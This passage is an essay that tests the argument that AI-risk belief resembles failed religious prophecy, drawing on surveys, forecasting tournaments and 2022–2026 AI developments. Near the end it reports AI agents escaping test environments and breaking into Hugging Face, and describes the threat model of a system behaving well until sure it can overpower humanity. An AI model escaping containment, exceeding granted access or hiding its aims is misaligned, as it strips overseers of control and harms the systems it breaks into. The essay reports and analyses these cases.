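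For a reader who is fooled by 60% of false arguments, each convincing argument multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1.5. Ten independent arguments of that strength would be enough, but arguments that come from one small community and are judged by one reader are not independent.

Experiments are a better source of large factors. If worried researchers predict that AI systems trained in a certain way will resist correction, and sceptics predict that they won't, a test can give strong evidence for one side. Several different tests can together justify a factor of 50, provided the worried researchers also lower their confidence when their predictions fail.

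MIRI responds the same way to Cegłowski's complaint that believers in superintelligence think they live at a uniquely important time. It agrees that this is unlikely before considering the evidence, but cites the economist Robin Hanson's list of four earlier pivotal times: the evolution of animal minds, the evolution of humans, the invention of agriculture, and industrialization. So enough evidence should be able to convince people that they are living through another one.

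### Bad company

Blanchard (2020), in *The Problem of Unwelcome Epistemic Company*, argues that learning who shares your belief is sometimes a reason to reconsider it. If people who reason badly share the belief, you may have reached it through the same bad reasoning. Suppose Jo thinks the COVID-19 lockdowns caused more deaths than they prevented, and then learns that most people who agree with her support a politician whose views she detests. On Blanchard's view, she may have a reason to reconsider, though many people would see none. Applied to AI, this would mean that someone who believes a superior being is coming, and finds that a long line of failed prophets believed the same, should check how they came to believe it.

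Piovarchy (2023), in *How I learned to stop worrying and ignore unwelcome epistemic company*, replies that such company is rarely evidence of error. He distinguishes people who are unreliable from people who are reliably wrong. Someone who guesses coin tosses correctly half the time gives you no information about the next toss, while someone who is always wrong would be as useful as someone who is always right. Reliably wrong people are very rare, because they would have to follow the evidence closely to keep missing the truth. If unwelcome company were usually evidence of error, he notes, you could become surer that aliens do not exist with each believer you met at a convention about them.

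By this reasoning, the prophets' failures are no evidence that AI is safe. But Piovarchy also describes a case in which Blanchard's worry is sound. If you believe that none of your friends like you, and you know that depression often produces that belief, you should doubt it until you have ruled out depression. The worry applies only if the faulty process is common among people like you and you haven't already allowed for it. The influence of Abrahamic cultures, which Briggs later suggests, could be such a process. People raised in those cultures would then have a reason to check how much of their view came from a familiar story rather than from the evidence.

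### Whether a millenarian could say the same

Thomas, the commenter whom Briggs had praised, accepted that the base rate was low. He also agreed that EA resembles religious fundamentalism in its willingness to take strange ideas seriously, and thought that an unusual number of senior EAs had once been fundamentalists or held other weird beliefs. He disagreed with Briggs about modest epistemology, the view that you should not trust your own reasoning over that of others who seem equally well placed. Thomas argued that, taken to an extreme, this view implies a one in three chance that you are asleep right now and a 31.1% chance that Christianity is the correct religion, which is roughly its share of the world's population.

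Thomas trusted the people working on AI risk because he thought they reasoned better than most millenarians. In his view, they thought for longer, invited criticism and tried to match their confidence to how often they were right. He said this was clear "from the inside", and that asking how it looked from the outside would just be modest epistemology again.

A millenarian could say much of this too. William Miller, the American preacher whose followers expected Christ to return in 1844, studied the Bible for years and worked through objections before he began to preach. He would have been sincere in calling himself careful. But he could not have offered a good record on questions that outsiders could check, which is the kind of evidence Thomas needs. If members of a community forecast ordinary events well and publicly change their minds when they are wrong, outsiders have some reason to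 trust them on a question nobody can check yet, but success on short-range questions is only modest evidence about a catastrophe decades away.

Thomas worried that the community's standards would slip, and put the chance at "probably over 10%". Another commenter said that most early converts to AI safety had weighed the arguments, but that this could change as the cause grew and people joined because of money, recruitment or the authority of its leaders. Someone objected that calling this "religious" stretched the word too far, since most people also take it on trust that the earth orbits the sun.

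Thomas also described a "train to crazy town". At each stop the ideas get weirder and the good you can do more than doubles, but at some point the ideas stop being correct. Briggs loved the phrase. Neither had a precise rule for when to stop following the ideas, but Briggs would stop sooner than Thomas.

### Funding work on a risk you doubt

One commenter thought a person could take Briggs's view seriously and still support work on AI risk, because so few people were doing it and a catastrophe would be so bad. *The basic argument for AI safety*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive justifies urgent investigation and spending on precautions.

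Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people alive, and that $200 million of research would remove a thousandth of that risk. The research would save 40,000 lives on average, at $5,000 each, which is close to common estimates for the best malaria charities. Longtermists would also count future generations and get a far better result. But if the chance is one in a billion, the cost rises to $25 billion per life. Briggs's phrase "very close to zero" could describe either probability, so it leaves open whether he should support the research.

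The commenter who proposed this defence said that something about it felt "sleazy and motivated", but could not find the flaw. One problem is that the man in Briggs's parable could use it too. If he promises a large enough heaven or threatens a bad enough hell, any probability above zero will justify giving him money. Rival prophets who demand opposite preparations may cancel each other out, but alignment research has a similar problem, since some of it could speed up the arrival of AGI. The calculation's figure of one thousandth assumes that the research helps at all, and the size of the stakes is not evidence that it does.

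In its reply to Cegłowski, MIRI gives a better reason not to ignore unlikely claims. It asks readers to imagine that Norman Borlaug, the plant scientist who bred high-yielding wheat, had predicted that he would save a billion lives. Someone taking the outside view would have rejected the prediction, since hardly anyone in history could credibly say the same. Dismissing everyone who makes such claims would nearly always be correct, but it would also mean dismissing the rare person like Borlaug. MIRI thinks such dismissals are acceptable when people can cheaply test the idea anyway, but not when they can't. A sceptic could accept that and fund a serious examination of the AI-risk argument, but wait for the results before funding much more.

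Another commenter said that people who do not really believe in a danger might give money or write software to help prevent it, but found it hard to imagine them doing the most important research well.

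## Three factual questions that divide the two sides

Briggs and his critics argued mostly from analogies, because in May 2022 they had little data on why people believed in AI risk or how well those believers could forecast. Researchers have since collected plenty of data on both questions, and AI has advanced a great deal.

### Deference and independent judgement

Like the commenter who had heard many EAs cite worried smart people, Clarke (2022) noticed how much people deferred to others. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, published five months after Briggs's post, discussed this problem in AI timelines, or estimates of when AGI will arrive. Clarke suspected that few of the people who quoted a date had worked it out themselves. They might all be treating one another's views as independent when everything they knew came from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

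Clarke also ran a small survey that October, in which 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a site with many of the same readers, ranked the three people they deferred to most on timelines. Two answers were at least twice as common as any other: the respondent's own judgement and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the work on AI risk. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. Clarke thought that Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky relied on similar assumptions, so even these few names did not represent separate opinions.

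The respondents were volunteers, and some may have exaggerated their independence, since people in this community admire those who form their own views. The survey covered only when AGI would come, not how dangerous it would be. Still, it supports Briggs in giving little weight to agreement within EA. If a hundred people get their dates from six, their agreement is roughly as much evidence as agreement among the six.

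A better test of circularity is to ask AI researchers who did not enter the field because they feared AI. AI Impacts, a research group with ties to the AI safety community, has surveyed such people several times. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. It offered payment and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 2,778 people (15%) took part. It asked some of them for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

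Katja Grace, who leads the survey, reports a check relevant to Briggs's objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The survey also asked how much thought people had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most, also had a median of 5%. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest of theirs, so the people most worried about AI cannot have produced the result by answering in large numbers.

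This is good evidence against circularity, but leaving out the people who had thought about the question also leaves out most of the people who knew much about it. A researcher who improves image recognition and cannot remember ever thinking about superintelligence has little special insight into human extinction, and may say 5% to mean "unlikely". Some researchers also disliked the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected to their framing and refused to take part. Grace treats the numbers as rough guesses and thinks they are useful mainly because they disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

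O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked a different question in *What are AI researchers worried about?* and got a very different impression. They emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of researchers named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and lost jobs (7%) were all more common answers. Only 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

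The two surveys are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might well worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. But Briggs was questioning the case for large spending on alignment, and that case depends on people treating the danger as a priority. O'Donovan and colleagues' results support him on this point, because most AI researchers in 2024 did not share the EA community's priorities, even if many of them would not rule out extinction.

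Estimates are much higher among people who choose to be involved with the issue. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event began, on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety and existential risk communities gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, though their question was not limited to AI. These groups may know more than the average researcher, but people who already believe in the risk are also the most likely to take part. Briggs was right to discount such figures, but discounting them does not reduce the estimate to almost nothing. Researchers with little interest in the subject still say 5%, ten times the 0.5% that came from counting 200 failed prophecies.

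More recent surveys suggest that concern has spread. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* covers people whose careers began far from EA. Most expect AGI-like systems within a few years, and a sizeable minority fear that people will lose control of them. By 2026, a newcomer could therefore find informed people who were worried without relying on the EA community. But some of these outsiders may have picked up the worry from EA writers, which a survey cannot easily detect.

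### Forecasts and failed prophecies

If AI forecasts worked like prophecies, believers would tend to predict too much too soon, and would keep believing when their predictions failed.

The most useful evidence on accuracy comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics made predictions about these subjects and tried to persuade one another. Superforecasters usually begin with base rates, much as Briggs does. They thought extinction from AI was far less likely than the experts did, and months of debate hardly changed either group's views.

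By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
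|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each result was two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Together, the four results favour the experts' view of AI progress, but by much less than the factor of about 65 they would give if they were independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models explains all of them. The superforecasters, who reasoned most like Briggs, were more surprised by AI than the experts, who were worried about it.

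Across all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends. The experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps experts expect fast change in whatever field they study, and AI was the field that did change fast.

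The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of existential risk. There are good forecasters on both sides, so their record so far gives no reason to prefer either view of extinction. This will disappoint anyone who, like the commenter Thomas, hopes to show that AI-risk researchers deserve trust because they reason well.

A later survey covered people much closer to the believers Briggs had in mind. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research group Epoch AI and two other organisations that forecast AI, describes 421 people who made predictions for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

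The survey respondents' short-run forecasts were quite good. They expected the best AI system to solve 40% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and it solved 40.7%. They guessed too high on a test of fixing real software (88% against 80.9%) and too low on cybersecurity tasks (62% against 82%). They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. People carried away by prophecy would have overestimated nearly everything. But respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, so the survey doesn't especially support the shortest timelines.

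Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved both earlier and later. Between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI Impacts found that researchers' expected dates for human-level AI had moved one to five decades earlier, depending on the question. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario that treated 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, but by that November he was giving a date of around 2030. The 59 people surveyed in February 2026 gave a median of 2033 for the year by which AGI was as likely as not to arrive. In September 2026, Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

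When progress was slower than in his scenario, Kokotajlo postponed his date well before 2027 arrived. A sceptic will notice that failed prophets also postpone their dates, but researchers had moved their dates earlier when progress was faster than they expected, and people who respond to evidence should revise in both directions. However, Clarke's respondents deferred to only a few people, including Kokotajlo and Christiano. When either of them changes his mind, many others may follow, and one person's revision can look like a new consensus.

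The best-known study of failed prophecy seems to imply that evidence would make little difference anyway. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small group led by Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and told her followers that flying saucers would rescue them. When neither came, the psychologists wrote, the group became more convinced and started seeking converts. The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, the idea that people struggle to hold conflicting beliefs and go to great lengths to reconcile them.

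In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) argues from newly opened archives that this account is largely false. Martin and her followers had been seeking converts for months before the date. Afterwards she recanted, and the group soon broke up. The psychologists also interfered. Martin's followers revered one of them, Riecken, as "Brother Henry", and on the night he openly doubted the prophecy, then announced that his faith had returned. Only then did Martin write the message that supposedly saved the prophecy, in which God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light.

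Other groups have mostly weakened after their predictions failed. Kelly cites a study of a Baha'i group that shrank and lost enthusiasm after its apocalypse failed to happen, and two studies that found failed predictions hurt recruitment among Jehovah's Witnesses. Some scholars of religion hold that such movements usually survive. Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find than ones that dissolved, and that two of the five groups counted as survivors in one influential review had fallen apart immediately.

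If Kelly is right, nobody should assume that believers in AI risk would keep their view whatever happened. But they have not yet faced a test like that of Martin's followers, who could see on 21 December that there was no flood. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25% will not find out on any particular day that they were wrong. AI forecasters have behaved unlike prophets on questions about technical progress, where they can be checked, but nobody knows how they would behave if decades passed without a catastrophe.

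### What AI systems have done since 2022

In 2022, the commenter who compared useful AI to prayers that work could point to systems that wrote passable text and computer code. The examples are now much more impressive. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In November 2026, mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of AI, confirming a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that no one had been able to prove since 1859.

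These results are strong evidence that very powerful AI is coming, which is one part of the dispute. Someone who in 2022 gave almost no weight to the idea that machines might soon surpass people at most intellectual work should give it a great deal now, even if they thought the record of prophecy was the right place to start.

A machine that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis might be safe, dangerous, or safe only when used carefully, so that ability doesn't show what AI will do to humanity. Cases where AI systems have done things their developers did not intend are more useful for judging the warning of catastrophe.

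The most serious known cases are recent. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models. Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents got out of test environments. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that future agents might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control.

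People who worry about alignment had long predicted that capable systems would get around the limits set for them, so these escapes are evidence for their view. How strong that evidence is depends on what the sceptics expected. Suppose the worried researchers had given such an incident an 80% chance of happening by 2026, and the sceptics 20%. The incident would then be four times as likely on the worried researchers' view, which would raise a 0.5% estimate of the chance of catastrophe to about 2%. Sceptics who think of AI as ordinary software, and expect such software to have security failures, would change their estimate less. The incident was also far smaller than the predicted catastrophe. An agent that breaks into a company's computers has shown that it can do harm without permission, but not that it could defeat a determined human effort to stop it.

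Other evidence of danger doesn't involve machines pursuing their own aims. During 2025, OpenAI raised its rating of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks of its models from medium to high. Epoch AI's forecasters had given that change only a 30% chance. Under the company's 2023 rules, a model could be rated high if it gave meaningful help to someone with basic scientific training who wanted to create such a threat. A terrorist with that kind of help is a frightening prospect, but the danger doesn't require a god-like AI. This fits Briggs's later view that people can doubt the god-like being without being complacent about AI.

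The prediction that AI will bring paradise has gained the least support. Mathematical proofs and $30 billion in yearly revenue show that AI is useful, and it may well speed up medicine and other sciences. But faster research falls far short of ending poverty and disease, and people could share the gains badly even if AI systems followed every instruction.

AI's arrival in stages also fits Briggs's parable poorly. People have been able to study each system, find faults and change their plans, as OpenAI did after the break-in at Hugging Face. This is a reason for hope, because people can learn from small failures before they face large ones. The most pessimistic researchers answer that this approach will fail at the stage that matters most. A system strong enough to overpower humanity might behave well until it was sure of winning, and people would then have no second chance. Tests on weaker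 systems can make this possibility more or less believable, but they cannot rule it out.
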